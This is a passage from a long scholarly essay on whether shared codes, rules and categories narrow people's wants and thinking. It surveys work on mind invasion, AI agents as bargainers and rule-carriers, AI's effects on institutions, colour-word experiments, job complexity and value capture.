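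The evidence on individual skills is less alarming than the image of people's own strength wasting away inside an exoskeleton. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies of pocket calculators in schools. Pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally kept or improved their pencil-and-paper skills, although sustained use seemed to hold back fourth graders. The effect probably depends on whether people keep practising the skill that the tool could replace.

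A formal rule can weaken the informal norm it was meant to support, and removing the rule does not necessarily restore the norm. In a study published in 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini followed ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which began to fine parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled. Gneezy and Rustichini suggested that parents had felt obliged to be considerate towards the staff and now felt they were paying for a service. The centres dropped the fine after about three months, but lateness stayed high. The study ended a few weeks later, so the old norm may have recovered eventually.

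### When the frame shapes the wearer

The philosopher Jan Slaby (2016) thinks the picture of people using supports for their own purposes is too flattering. In *Mind Invasion*, he calls it the "user/resource model" and finds it throughout the work of Clark and his followers. In their standard examples, a person who already knows what they want picks up a notebook, a phone or a piece of music to help them think or feel better, and Slaby asks where that person's wants came from.

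He imagines an intern at a large company. She has to learn the work, but also when to joke, how much enthusiasm to show, and which worries to keep to herself. Her colleagues are warm when she gets it right and slightly cold when she doesn't. Some years later, as a full employee, she has to look after a new intern, and for a moment she sees how strange it all is. She routinely works long hours, suffers when her division does badly, and talks to her superiors in a relaxed way that leaves little room for disagreement.

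Slaby calls this mind invasion when it goes against what the person wanted before and harms them in the long run. Recruitment makes it more effective, because firms select people whose inclinations and weak spots suit the job, and these people then feel at home. His everyday example is work e-mail. It gives employees real power by letting them work from anywhere, but it also makes them crave messages and fear missing something, which extends work into their evenings. In *Immersion at Work*, Mühlhoff and Slaby (2018) go further and describe feeling itself as a subtle device for governing people at work.

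If Slaby is right, shared rules can change what people want while helping them act, which may leave them more capable of pursuing goals that serve somebody else. Better-fitting rules won't solve this problem for the exoskeleton view. Slaby's argument supports Enfield's claim about wants better than Enfield's economic arguments did. But the intern is an invented case, and Slaby doesn't measure how often workplaces change people this deeply or how long the change lasts after they leave.

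He also raises an objection to his own view. It isn't clear what an uninvaded mind would be like, since everyone's wants come largely from their surroundings. The person who has to judge whether a workplace has harmed her is partly a product of it.

Achim Stephan and Sven Walter's reply begins from this point. Walter and Stephan (2023), in *Situated Affectivity and Mind Shaping*, proposed a broader category that includes influences that may do people good. Schools change what children care about, and patients go to therapists in order to be changed. In their 2025 article, Stephan and Walter use "mind shaping" for the whole category and "mind invasion" only for the harmful cases. They also show that a person can use a resource and be shaped by it at the same time. Gamblers choose to visit a casino for fun, but its owners have designed it to make them lose more than they realise.

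This corrects Slaby's emphasis but doesn't answer his question about who should judge the harm. Stephan and Walter accept that people often disagree about it. On websites that promote anorexia, members with the illness feel understood and at home, while their families think the sites make them sicker. Medical evidence supports the families, including a much higher death rate among people with anorexia. The members' contentment is therefore not a reliable guide to whether the sites harm them. Weber thought the same about his satisfied specialists, but evidence this clear is rare in workplaces.

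Google's European headquarters in Dublin is a more typical case. Stephan and Walter report that it has five restaurants, 42 small kitchens, a pool and a fitness centre. They think so much comfort could erode employees' lives outside work and their sense of what a good life is, even if the company only meant to keep them healthy. An employee might reply that she likes the pool and has never been happier, and the building's design doesn't prove her wrong.

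Knowing what an employee can still do about her workplace's influence would be more informative than knowing whether she feels content. Slaby asks whether the people affected have enough of a say in how their institutions develop. Stephan and Walter add that employees' control over a workplace's influence depends partly on whether other jobs are available. Someone who can disagree openly with her manager, sees friends who live differently and could find work elsewhere has some ways to test whether she still shares the company's goals. An employee without these has fewer ways to find out, even if she feels just as content.

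## Two views of AI as a carrier of shared rules

Until recently, people had to learn most of their shared rules or look them up in files. AI systems can now store and apply many of these rules. Heylighen and some economists expect this to make people freer. Others, including the political scientist Henry Farrell and the law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, worry that people will no longer be able to examine the rules.

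### Rules that chain into a workflow

In his September 2026 reply to Enfield, Heylighen breaks a code down into distinctions and connections. A distinction is a category that people agree on, such as "dog" as opposed to "cat". A connection is a condition-action rule, an idea he takes from AI research. It has the form "if X is the case, do Y", or X → Y. The action usually produces a new condition, which another rule covers, so rules form chains such as A → B, B → C. Chains can branch and rejoin, and a rule can require two conditions at once, as in A + B → C.

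In this notation, a simplified visa office might look like this:

- form complete + fee paid → interview
- interview → visa granted
- interview → visa refused
- visa granted → permission to travel

Heylighen thinks such a network coordinates people only if it is coherent, with no gaps, ambiguities or inconsistencies. An applicant with only one name falls into a gap, because no rule covers an empty given-name box. The State Department closed this gap by adding a rule to write "FNU" for people with one name, but that rule doesn't fit the ones that banks and Alberta's offices follow, so the network as a whole can be incoherent even if each office's own rules are coherent.

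More rules could close such gaps, but people can learn only so many. If cases differ in ten yes-or-no respects, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations are possible, and twenty respects give more than a million. No clerk could learn a separate rule for each, so an office has to lump cases together. Heylighen adds that people find it harder to communicate as concepts and rules multiply. Shared rules are also hard to change, partly because groups use punishment, outrage and shame to make dissenters conform.

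Heylighen thinks the web and AI could remove the limit on concepts and rules and let them multiply "without bound". He would delegate the formal codes to the technological part of his Global Brain, so that people could deal with one another, and with plants and animals, in a "playful, intuitive manner". He calls the most hopeful version of this a "Return to Eden". His commentary doesn't describe daily life in such a world, but a traveller with only one name might arrive at a border and never see a form, because the two countries' systems would match her records.

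This extends Gehlen's idea of relief. Gehlen wanted people to take their rules for granted, whereas in Heylighen's account they would not even need to know them. But automating a rule doesn't change its result, since Heylighen's notation, A → B, doesn't specify whether a clerk or a computer carries out the step. If software applied every rule in the visa office, an applicant might have less paperwork and finer categories might suit her better, but she would still be refused a visa if she met the conditions for refusal.

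### Bargains in place of uniform rules

Some economists hope AI will replace many uniform rules with individual agreements. Ronald Coase argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict without regulation if bargaining were cheap and easy. Usually it is neither, because of what economists call transaction costs, the costs of finding the other party, agreeing on terms and enforcing them. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier argues that AI agents, programs that negotiate and act for people, could reduce a $10,000 legal bill to pennies. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity.

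One of his examples is a delivery truck whose route passes people's homes. Suppose the route includes two streets, and a detour around either costs the truck's owner $4. The fumes do $1 worth of harm on the first street and $10 on the second, where a child has asthma.

| | First street | Second street | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule: the truck uses both streets | $1 | $10 | $11 |
| A ban: the truck avoids both streets | $4 | $4 | $8 |
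| Bargains: the truck uses only the first street | $1 | $4 | $5 |

The bargains save $3 compared with the ban, so they are worthwhile only if negotiating them costs less than $3. A single phone call could use up that saving, which helps explain why cities rely on bans. Software agents could negotiate the bargains each time the truck plans a route, and could drop the price to zero for a woman in labour on her way to hospital.

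Krier applies the same reasoning to airlines, which can't tell a life-threatening peanut allergy from a mild one and so treat all passengers alike. If agents could credibly report how much each passenger needs a nut-free cabin, the rule could vary from flight to flight. He calls this a shift "from statute to thermostat". *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a similar plan for authors, whose agents would negotiate separate licences with AI developers, but it also warns of "agentic market failures".

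The $5 total doesn't show who pays. If residents have a right to clean air, the truck's owner pays the first street at least $1 and also pays for the detour around the second. If trucks have a right to use the road, the family has to pay the owner at least $4 to protect their child. If they can't afford it, the truck drives through and does the $10 of harm. Krier accepts this and calls the starting allocation of rights a constitutional choice, which he leaves to existing law and democratic politics. He would also subsidise agents for poor people, and let residents decide things like a neighbourhood's character by equal votes instead of money. Who has to pay whom would therefore still depend on uniform rules.

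Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues are more cautious in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025). They expect agents to make searching, negotiating and monitoring much easier, and to make some neglected market designs practical. For example, a well-known method for matching workers with employers requires everyone to rank all their options, which few people could do unaided. They also point out that saving one person effort can create problems for others. If an agent can write a tailored job application with almost no effort from the applicant, employers will receive far more of them, and an application will no longer show that someone particularly wants the job. They leave open whether people would be better off overall.

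Bargaining can fail even when it takes no money or effort. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) argues this about firms that automate their workers' jobs. The resulting loss of demand falls partly on other firms, so all of them might gain from agreeing to hold back. But each firm does better by automating, whatever the others do, so firms break the agreement. The residents of a street could face a similar problem if each hopes the neighbours will pay the trucks to stay away.

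Krier discusses the opposite case, in which one homeowner blocks a deal that everyone else wants by demanding an absurd price. He suggests that homeowners form a voluntary club that pools their demands into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. He would also tax people on the value they claim, to make exaggeration expensive. The tax would work only if nobody could opt out, so it would again be a uniform rule.

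### Coarse-graining and the grades of grain

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare large models with writing, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. They object to thinking of the models as intelligent agents. A language model summarises an enormous body of text, so somebody who asks a chatbot to help with a cover letter is indirectly using what thousands of earlier applicants wrote. The comparison still applies to models that negotiate and act for people, since these depend on the same kind of summary.

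In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi call such a summary a coarse-graining, a simplified representation of something complex that is meant to keep the important features. Their example comes from William Cronon's history of Chicago. In the nineteenth century, traders there began to sort grain into grades so that buyers no longer had to inspect it. Honest traders benefited, but grain elevator owners, who bought from farmers, found they could profit by mixing grades.

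Suppose grain needs a quality score of 60 to count as grade one, which sells for $1 a bushel, while grade two sells for 80 cents. One farmer brings a bushel that scores 64 and another brings one that scores 58. The elevator owner pays them $1.80, mixes the two bushels, which now score 61, and sells both as grade one for $2. The extra 20 cents comes from differences in quality that the grades don't record. Farmers felt cheated, but they had trouble organising against a system that looked technical and was hard to explain.

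Farrell and Shalizi therefore ask what a coarse-graining leaves out and who gains from the omission. Developers train AI models to perform well on average, at the expense of performance in rare situations, and a model may give no sign that a situation is rare. The efficient codes in Crémer and colleagues' model involve the same trade-off. Farrell and Shalizi also draw on the computer scientists Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, who argue that an official can use a strange case to refine their understanding of a policy, while an algorithm applies the boundary it has already learned.

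This is a good reason to doubt that an unlimited supply of categories would solve the problem of the unusual applicant. But a model that does worse on rare cases than on common ones might still handle the rare ones better than a busy clerk would. Rothschild, in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, a comment on Shahidi and colleagues, complains that researchers tend to compare AI agents with a nearly all-knowing ideal instead of the people they would replace.

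Farrell and Shalizi also criticise a chapter in which Krier, Justin Bullock and Samuel Hammond envisage AI systems doing an agency's work efficiently and dispassionately. They object that public agencies pursue goals with no common measure. The Work Projects Administration, an American agency of the 1930s and 1940s, had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving the unemployed immediate help, and no calculation could determine how much of one was worth how much of the other. Krier's bargains have a common measure in money, so the harm to the child on the second street counts only as far as someone can pay to prevent it. That is presumably one reason he keeps votes for some decisions.

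The essay's view of translation is closer to Heylighen's. The American armed services use terms so differently that the Department of Defense has a programme to standardise them. Language models are very good at translating between such jargons, and the Army pilots over Iraq in 1994 might have learned from a model that the Air Force counted their helicopters as "aircraft". With such a translator, departments could cooperate while keeping their own precise codes. Farrell and Shalizi think the benefits probably outweigh the drawbacks, though they warn that smooth translation can hide differences in how the services operate.

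### What people learn by running an institution

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2026) argue that AI damages institutions even when it works as its designers intended. They use "institution" to mean the shared norms and values of a whole field, such as medicine or journalism, and they think institutions survive because the people in them keep adapting. For example, the March of Dimes was a charity devoted to curing polio. After the polio vaccine succeeded, somebody had to ask what the charity was now for, and it turned to birth defects and premature birth.

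Hartzog and Silbey think AI makes people less likely to ask questions. Staff who hand over skilled work to AI get out of practice, and newcomers no longer learn it from them. When a system makes a choice automatically, there may be no meeting where someone could object. People who deal mostly with software also form fewer ties with colleagues and get less practice at disagreeing with them. Hartzog and Silbey expect institutions that rely on AI to become rigid and lose the public's trust.

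A clerk who applies a rule, which Heylighen writes as A → B, can also notice when B is a bad result and ask a superior to change the rule. This helps explain the worry about AI, since software can take over applying the rule without anyone taking over the job of noticing bad results and asking for changes. Weber thought officials were already turning into cogs. To the extent that he was right, there is less human judgment for AI to displace.

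Some proposals aim to keep humans accountable and able to check the systems they use. Hartzog and Silbey doubt that these safeguards would last, because people under pressure to save time or money take shortcuts.

Andrew Perlman, a law school dean, replied to Hartzog and Silbey by asking what they were comparing AI with. As Paul Horwitz explains in a 2026 review for Jotwell, Perlman thinks they describe how institutions are supposed to work rather than how they do. Somebody who can't afford a lawyer may have to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help at all. Hartzog and Silbey admit that institutions have been "fragile and ineffective for some time". Perlman's reply is convincing about the person who needs advice today, but less convincing about a slow loss of expertise, because that client can't see whether a firm that relies on AI is still training lawyers.

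Horwitz reads the article as arguing for precaution because the damage could be catastrophic and irreversible. But he suspects that respect for institutional roles was already collapsing and that AI only speeds this up. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, admires the article but thinks it applies to current generative AI, not to every possible kind.

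### Rules that nobody sees

Heylighen hopes that people will stop "feeling oppressed by rigid rules", but they could stop feeling oppressed while the rules still bind them. Hartzog and Silbey imagine a taxpayer who gets a demand for $100,000 in back taxes. A new AI system calculated the sum, and the government trusts it without knowing exactly how it reached that figure. The taxpayer has no rule to study or form to fill in, but still has to pay and can't find out what to dispute.

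Heylighen could reply that people already live comfortably with rules they don't see. Most English speakers couldn't state the grammar rules they follow, and shoppers rely on prices they couldn't explain. But hidden rules seem fairly harmless where people can recognise a bad result and get around it. A speaker whose sentence fails usually finds out at once and can try another, and a shopper who dislikes a price can often go elsewhere, while the taxpayer can do neither.

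Farrell and Shalizi expect bad results involving AI to be hard to describe, because there may be no ordinary words for what a model leaves out. Citizens could end up like the Chicago farmers, aware that something is hurting them but unable to explain how. Delegating rules to AI may well give people more options and more power to carry out their plans, but it would do less for their freedom to question their own goals, because they have little occasion to question rules they never encounter.

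### Who sets the terms

Heylighen describes codes as self-organising, meaning they emerge from many local interactions without a designer. This describes a language well, but it fits a commercial AI system poorly because the owner can alter the system's instructions overnight. His account of how codes arise therefore leaves open who would control the machines that hold them.

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish a "bring-your-own" agent, which the user controls, from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a platform provides as a bowling alley provides shoes. The platform's agent is convenient and may work better on its own site, but it can steer customers towards whatever is most profitable for the platform. MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* describes a customer who is happy with the price an agent has found but can't tell whether it was the best offer or whether the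 agent had a reason to favour sponsored products.

Krier relies mainly on competition, expecting users to abandon agents that serve somebody else. But a satisfied customer can't tell that an agent is doing so. Rothschild also expects agents under the user's control to win, but he warns that platforms could prevent this by blocking outside agents from communicating with their own. Farrell and colleagues recall that printing eventually got libel laws and peer review, and banking got deposit insurance, but only because people worked for them. Krier also wants some protections like these, including courts to enforce the agents' contracts. These writers disagree more about how much competition can do alone than about whether agents need any rules.

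### Complaining about terms made for one person

A uniform rule lets people check their treatment by comparing it with other people's. If two families have the same income and only one gets a benefit that depends on income alone, the benefits office has made a mistake. When each person has individual terms, a difference doesn't prove a mistake, because the system is supposed to produce differences. Shahidi and colleagues describe how this could happen with prices. A firm that knows its customers well may offer them products that suit them, or charge more to those least likely to go elsewhere.

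AI could combine the precision of Weber's bureaucracy with the unpredictability of the case-by-case rule he contrasted it with. The firm that runs a system might calculate every decision precisely, while the people affected can't predict any of them. Hartzog and Silbey object to unexplained legal decisions on similar grounds, because nobody can tell whether another person in the same situation would get the same result.

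Krier can fairly answer that uniform rules already fail people with unusual needs, few of whom have the time or money to fight. He imagines the AI agents of 10,000 residents forming a coalition almost instantly and naming a single price for accepting a factory's pollution. He also describes a billionaire who wants to close a public beach for a party and has to make everyone who would lose access an offer that anyone could inspect. Applicants who have only one name have no comparable way to bargain today.

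But he also wants to use cryptography to help keep the preferences behind people's bargains private. The family on the second street might then learn that another street got a higher price for its clean air, but not whether that was because a child there was sicker or the residents had a better agent.

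## Do shared categories and rules narrow what a person understands?

Everyone in this dispute accepts that codes limit what people can put on a form or say quickly to a stranger, but they disagree about whether codes also limit what people notice and think. In *How to Evolve an Iron Cage*, Enfield tries to explain why cultures "universally limit people's worlds of thought, action, and feeling", and Weber feared that office life was turning people into cogs. Neither measured the effect. Researchers who have tried to measure it have mostly studied colour words, jobs and rankings.

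### Colour words and colour vision

The idea that language shapes thought is associated with Edward Sapir and Benjamin Lee Whorf, American linguists of the early twentieth century. In its popular form, the idea is that a language is a prison for the mind. Sean Carroll (2022) interviewed N.J. Enfield about his book *Language vs. Reality* in *N.J. Enfield on Why Language Is Good for Lawyers and Not Scientists*, and Enfield said that neither Sapir nor Whorf had explicitly put it that way. Whorf, who also inspected fires for an insurance company, noticed that workers were careless with cigarettes around fuel drums they called "empty", which were full of explosive fumes. He thought the word had misled them. Enfield points out that Whorf heard these descriptions from people who were explaining a fire. They had a reason to blame the word, so the example is poor evidence of what they were thinking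 before the fire.

Enfield himself claims in the book that words only have to be good enough for people to coordinate. Humans can tell apart about two million shades of colour. A paint shop might have names for 5,000 of them, and no language has more than about a dozen basic colour words. On average, a paint name would cover 400 shades and a basic colour word more than 150,000. Someone who asks a friend to fetch "the red one" from a car park only needs a word that distinguishes that car from the others, and a more exact word would take effort without helping.

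This explains why language describes the world so coarsely, but the friend in the car park can still see which red it is. Enfield accepts that people perceive far more than they can name. He worries that people who are satisfied with a label tend to stop looking.

Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007), in *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, tested whether colour words affect how people see. Russian has no single word for blue, so its speakers have to choose between *goluboy*, for lighter blues, and *siniy*, for darker ones. The experimenters showed people one blue square above two others and asked which of the lower two matched it. All three squares stayed on the screen, so people had almost nothing to remember, and every question had a right answer.

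When the two lower squares were close in shade, Russian speakers took 1,288 milliseconds if both had the same Russian name and 1,164 if they had different names, an advantage of 124 milliseconds, or about a tenth. With 21 Russian speakers in the analysis, that is a little over half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call a medium-sized effect. English speakers showed no such advantage, and Russian speakers lost it when the shades were further apart.

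The effect also disappeared when Russian speakers silently rehearsed a string of digits while they looked, which occupied their inner speech. Holding a spatial pattern in mind made almost no difference. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language* sets out two explanations. Years of speaking Russian might have permanently changed people's vision, or the words might be helping at the moment of looking. A permanent change should have persisted while they rehearsed digits, so the second explanation fits better.

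The experiment also provides evidence against the idea that categories confine people. At the end, Winawer and colleagues asked the English speakers to sort the same 20 squares into "light blue" and "dark blue". On average they put the boundary between the eighth and ninth squares, as the Russians did, so they could draw the Russian distinction when asked. *Language and Color Perception* likewise reports that only Korean speakers had an advantage at the boundary between Korean colour terms that English lacks, although both groups could detect equally small differences.

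### A replication that found nothing

Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020), in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, repeated the matching task with 17 Russian speakers and 18 others at a Scottish university, then with 20 Russian speakers in Moscow, whose responses averaged about 568 milliseconds. They showed each pair of colours many more times than Winawer and colleagues had. They did not detect faster responses from Russian speakers in either experiment when the two shades had different names.

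Martinovic and colleagues suspect that differences in brightness produced the original result. People can find dark shades harder to tell apart on a light background. Suppose they take 1,400 milliseconds to tell apart two dark blues, 1,200 for a pair that crosses the boundary and 1,150 for two light blues. The pairs that share a name then average 1,275, so the boundary pairs are 75 milliseconds faster even if words play no part. The Russian speakers in the 2007 study were slow overall, which could have exaggerated such a difference.

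However, this explanation doesn't account for why rehearsing digits removed the advantage in 2007, since dark blues should be just as hard to tell apart while someone is rehearsing digits. Martinovic and colleagues didn't repeat that part of the experiment. They also used a narrower range of blues and left out the easy trials, which may have made the difficult ones seem less difficult. It is therefore uncertain whether colour words affect matching, and if they do, the effect probably depends on the details of the task.

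They did find a difference in naming. In the Scottish experiment, Russian speakers switched from one name to the other over a narrower range of shades than the other participants did when they sorted the squares into light and dark blue. But the boundary between the two Russian names moved. When the experimenters showed the Moscow participants more light shades than dark ones against a white background, the participants began calling some medium blues *siniy* that they would otherwise have called *goluboy*. The boundary between *goluboy* and green did not move.

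The evidence on memory is more consistent. In a typical experiment, people see a colour briefly and then pick it out from a pair. *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* reports that English speakers do better when one of the pair is green and the other blue. Speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, do better when the two colours have different names in Berinmo. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Winawer and colleagues quote, found results of this kind banal. He argued that people store both an image and a name, and remember better with two fallible memories than with one.

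Pinker's explanation is plausible, but the effect still matters. Most of what people in an office know about a case comes from memory or a file. If names help them remember some differences, unnamed ones are more likely to be lost by the time someone has to decide.

Wording can also direct attention among speakers of the same language. Enfield describes a study of emergency calls in Perth, Western Australia, where the script told call-takers to say, "Tell me exactly what happened." Some said "what's happened" instead. Callers who heard the scripted wording tended to tell the story that led up to the emergency, while those who heard the other described the patient's present condition. Each caller knew about both, but the question affected which they mentioned, and a different question would have brought out the rest.

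### One word, many concepts

If a shared vocabulary made people think alike, speakers of one language would mean much the same thing by its common nouns. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* with 1,799 people in the United States. Half answered questions about animals and half about American politicians. Each person had one target, such as a finch, and answered 36 questions like "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Every question came up twice.

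People gave the same answer both times in 88 percent of cases, but two different people agreed only 50 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. If everyone shared a single concept of a finch and differed only through carelessness, the two figures would be about the same. Marti and colleagues then used a statistical model to sort people into groups with similar answers, adding groups only when the answers required them. To estimate how many versions of a concept their sample had missed, they used a method that ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species. They concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty versions in the population.

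Participants also overestimated how many people out of a hundred would agree with each answer. In another experiment, people chose which descriptions fitted each animal or politician. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Most agreed that Donald Trump is rich and not humble, but opinion was divided on whether he is interesting.

The figure of ten to thirty may overstate how far people's concepts differ. A penguin is more like a chicken in its ancestry but more like a whale in that it swims in cold seas. Two people who know exactly the same things about penguins could give different answers because they are comparing different features. The high self-consistency doesn't rule this out, since someone who settled on one kind of comparison would probably keep to it for the rest of a short session. Marti and colleagues accept that similarity judgements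 have this weakness, but argue that differences in answers must still reflect some underlying difference.

On either interpretation, people who use the same word can have quite different concepts of what it refers to. This supports Enfield's claim that words need only be good enough for coordination. A shopper and a butcher can do business over a chicken without agreeing on which other things are similar to it. The same evidence also counts against his inference from uniform codes to uniform minds, because a group that needs its members to use the same words doesn't need them to share the same concepts, and apparently they don't.

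The experiment does show, though, that people fail to notice when others mean something different by the same word. They rarely find out because the word works in ordinary conversation. The Army and the Air Force had this problem with the word "aircraft" over Iraq. It can also prolong an ordinary quarrel, if people think they disagree about a policy when they actually differ over a term in it.

### What rules do to officials

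Weber's worry about officials concerns habits of mind more than vocabulary. In his 1940 essay "Bureaucratic Structure and Personality", the sociologist Robert Merton explained how an office might produce such habits. An office works well only if its officials behave predictably, so it trains them to follow rules, and a secure career with regular promotion gives them good reason to comply. Gradually they come to value the rules for their own sake and forget their purpose. They then apply the rules even in cases nobody foresaw, and the discipline that makes the office efficient in general makes it fail in those cases. Merton borrowed the economist Thorstein Veblen's phrase "trained incapacity" for skills that become a handicap when conditions change.

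One of Merton's examples was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who flew the explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen wanted to become an American citizen, which required five years' continuous residence. Officials decided that going to Antarctica had interrupted his residence, even though he had gone there on Byrd's American expedition.

The decision was rigid, but it doesn't show what the officials understood. They may have seen how absurd it was but lacked the authority to make an exception. Merton's essay consists of argument and illustration, so it can't show whether officials no longer see a rule's purpose or see it but aren't allowed to act on it. He also left open whether offices make people rigid or attract people who already are.

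The sociologist Melvin Kohn tested the general claim in "Bureaucratic Man" (1971), using a national survey from 1964. The survey covered 3,101 American men with civilian jobs of at least 25 hours a week, about three-quarters of those selected (Schooler, Mulatu and Oates, 2004, *Occupational Self-Direction, Intellectual Functioning, and Self-Directed Orientation in Older Workers*). Kohn judged how bureaucratic an organisation was by its levels of supervision, and compared men in more and less bureaucratic organisations.

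Kohn found that men in bureaucracies were more intellectually flexible, more open to new experience, and more likely to value self-direction over conformity, whereas Merton's argument implied that they would be more rigid. The differences were small but consistent. They arose partly because bureaucracies employed better-educated men, but Kohn attributed more of the effect to working conditions, especially job security, and also to somewhat higher pay and more complex work. Job security may matter because people whose boss can't dismiss them on a whim have less to fear from unfamiliar ideas.

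Kohn's survey is good evidence against the view that large organisations generally dull the people in them. It is weaker evidence against Merton, who was writing about officials applying rules to the public. The survey measured general habits of mind, so it could have missed an official who thinks flexibly about most things but has become rigid about a regulation he applies many times a day.

### Jobs that leave little to decide

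Kohn and the psychologist Carmi Schooler then asked which features of a job affect how people think. The most important was substantive complexity, their term for how much thought and independent judgement the work requires. They also looked at how routine and how closely supervised the work was.

The researchers measured intellectual flexibility partly through everyday problems. Interviewers asked each man what he would want to know before choosing between two sites for a hamburger stand, and what arguments he could think of for and against cigarette advertising on television. The answers showed how many considerations occurred to him and whether he could see both sides. This is closer to Weber's worry than colour matching is, because it concerns what people think to ask.

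Complex jobs may go to people who already think flexibly. To study this, Kohn and Schooler had interviewers return in 1974 to about a quarter of the men first interviewed in 1964 who were still under 65. Their 1978 paper, *The Reciprocal Effects of the Substantive Complexity of Work and Intellectual Flexibility*, reports a correlation of about 0.93 between the men's flexibility in 1964 and in 1974, after correction for measurement error. The men's relative positions had therefore hardly changed in ten years, which left little for their jobs to explain. The complexity of a man's current job still affected his flexibility, about a quarter as strongly as his flexibility ten years earlier did.

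Kohn and Schooler's *Job Conditions and Personality* also found that flexible and self-directed men moved over time into more responsible jobs with more freedom. This selection and the effect of work on personality reinforce each other. If two men differ slightly in flexibility when they leave school, and only the more flexible one gets work that keeps him thinking, the gap between them will probably grow. Schooler and colleagues found that both effects persisted when they interviewed the men again in 1994–95, and concluded that the process widens the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged people.

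Kohn and Schooler write in *Occupational Experience and Psychological Functioning* that a job affects a man's thinking mainly because "it confronts him with demands he must try to meet". In their explanation, people whose work rewards them for weighing things up get better at it and carry the habit into the rest of their lives, while those whose work never requires it get out of practice.

Nobody assigned these men to jobs at random, so the results depend on a statistical model to separate the effect of the job from the effect of the man. The model assumes that certain background factors directly influence only one of them, and if that assumption is wrong, so are the estimates. Some of the job measures were also subjective. To measure supervision, Kohn and Schooler asked workers how free they felt to disagree with their supervisor, and a confident man might report more freedom than a timid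 one in the same job. Later research has not removed the doubt. Hülür, Siebert and Wahl (2020), in *The Role of Perceived Work Environment and Work Activities*, note that people in stimulating jobs do better on cognitive tests, but the link with changes over time is less clear.

If Kohn and Schooler are right, whether shared rules narrow people's thinking depends on how much the rules leave them to decide, not on how many rules they have to learn. A surgeon has to learn far more terms, categories and procedures than someone who packs boxes, yet the surgeon's job is more complex. An office could therefore narrow its clerks' thinking by writing a rule for every case, or exercise it by giving them a purpose and asking them to work out which rule fits.

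### When a score becomes a goal

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that institutions can change what people want, a possibility none of these studies examines. He calls the process value capture. Someone starts with rich and subtle values, or values that are still developing. They enter a setting that offers a simplified version, usually a number, and that version comes to dominate their reasoning. For example, a person might buy a step counter to become healthier and end up walking on a sore knee to reach 10,000 steps.

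Institutions have good reasons to simplify. Nguyen draws on the historian Theodore Porter, who argued that people who don't know each other can easily share numbers because numbers leave out so much context. An employer who has never met a student's teachers can understand the student's average grade, while a teacher's long description would take time to read and be hard to compare with others. This is the same trade-off as in Crémer and colleagues' model of shared codes. Nguyen adds that simplified measures attract people because they are clear. Someone who wants to be wise can never be sure how well they are doing, but they can check a grade or a follower count every day.

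Nguyen thinks people lose something when they adopt the number as a goal. Values need to be adjusted to a person's life, and people normally do this as they find out what satisfies them. An institution, however, chooses its measure for its own purposes and applies it to everyone. He compares such values to clothes bought off the rack. A person who adopts them skips this adjustment and may also stop noticing what the measure leaves out.

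Nguyen draws much of his evidence from *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), a study of American law school rankings by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, based on more than two hundred interviews. The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* combines measures such as test scores and reputation into a single list. Schools changed their practices to climb it, for example by giving scholarships to applicants with high scores instead of those who most needed the money. Nguyen argues that many applicants, too, now rely on the list to decide which school is best, when they might have asked which kind of legal education suited them.

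The interviews show that rankings change behaviour, but it is less clear whether they change values. Many of the administrators disliked the rankings and could explain what was wrong with them, but complied because their school would lose students and money if it fell in the list. This is the kind of confinement Baehr associates with a cage, since the administrators knew what they were giving up. Even applicants who follow the ranking may do so only because they think employers follow it too. Showing value capture would require finding that applicants still cared about the ranking when it no longer affected their prospects.

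Experiments on personal tracking come closer to testing this, though they don't settle it. In 2016 the marketing researcher Jordan Etkin published studies in which people measured how much they coloured in, walked or read. They tended to do more of the activity but enjoy it less, and were less inclined to continue afterwards. Measuring evidently changed how the activity felt, but people who had fully adopted the number as a goal should have wanted to keep raising it.

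Value capture may not always be harmful. A simple target can help people act on a value they already hold, for example by getting someone to exercise more after years of vaguely meaning to. People may also knowingly choose a narrow goal and drop it afterwards, as they do in games. Nobody forms their values alone, either. Nguyen grants that people get values from their families and communities, but he thinks they can adapt those more easily than a fixed public score. The difference seems to be one of degree, and it depends on whether people can still put the score aside and ask what it was for.

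### Saying, noticing and thinking

The strongest evidence is that shared categories and rules limit what people say. Forms and rankings leave out much of what people know, and even in ordinary speech a general word is usually enough.

Codes also affect what people notice, though less than the image of a cage suggests. Named differences are easier to remember, a question directs attention to one part of a situation, and a familiar word hides disagreement about its meaning. In all these cases, people can notice what they missed, but they need someone with a reason to point it out. The English speakers, for instance, drew the line between light and dark blue when asked.

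None of these studies found a person who couldn't grasp an idea because their code lacked a category for it. Heylighen's example of the warm-blooded dog shows that people can't use a category they haven't learned, but they can learn it, usually through words they already know. Kohn and Schooler come closest to showing a lasting effect on thought, but they link it to jobs that give people little to decide, and some jobs with elaborate codes give people a lot to decide.

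Enfield's strongest claim is harder to test because it concerns things that stay in the passive field, where nobody thinks of them. Asking people whether they have considered an alternative brings it to their attention, so even if they understand it easily, they might never have thought of it themselves. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against a limit on what people can think, but they don't show how much people never think of.

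## How hard is it to leave or change a shared code?

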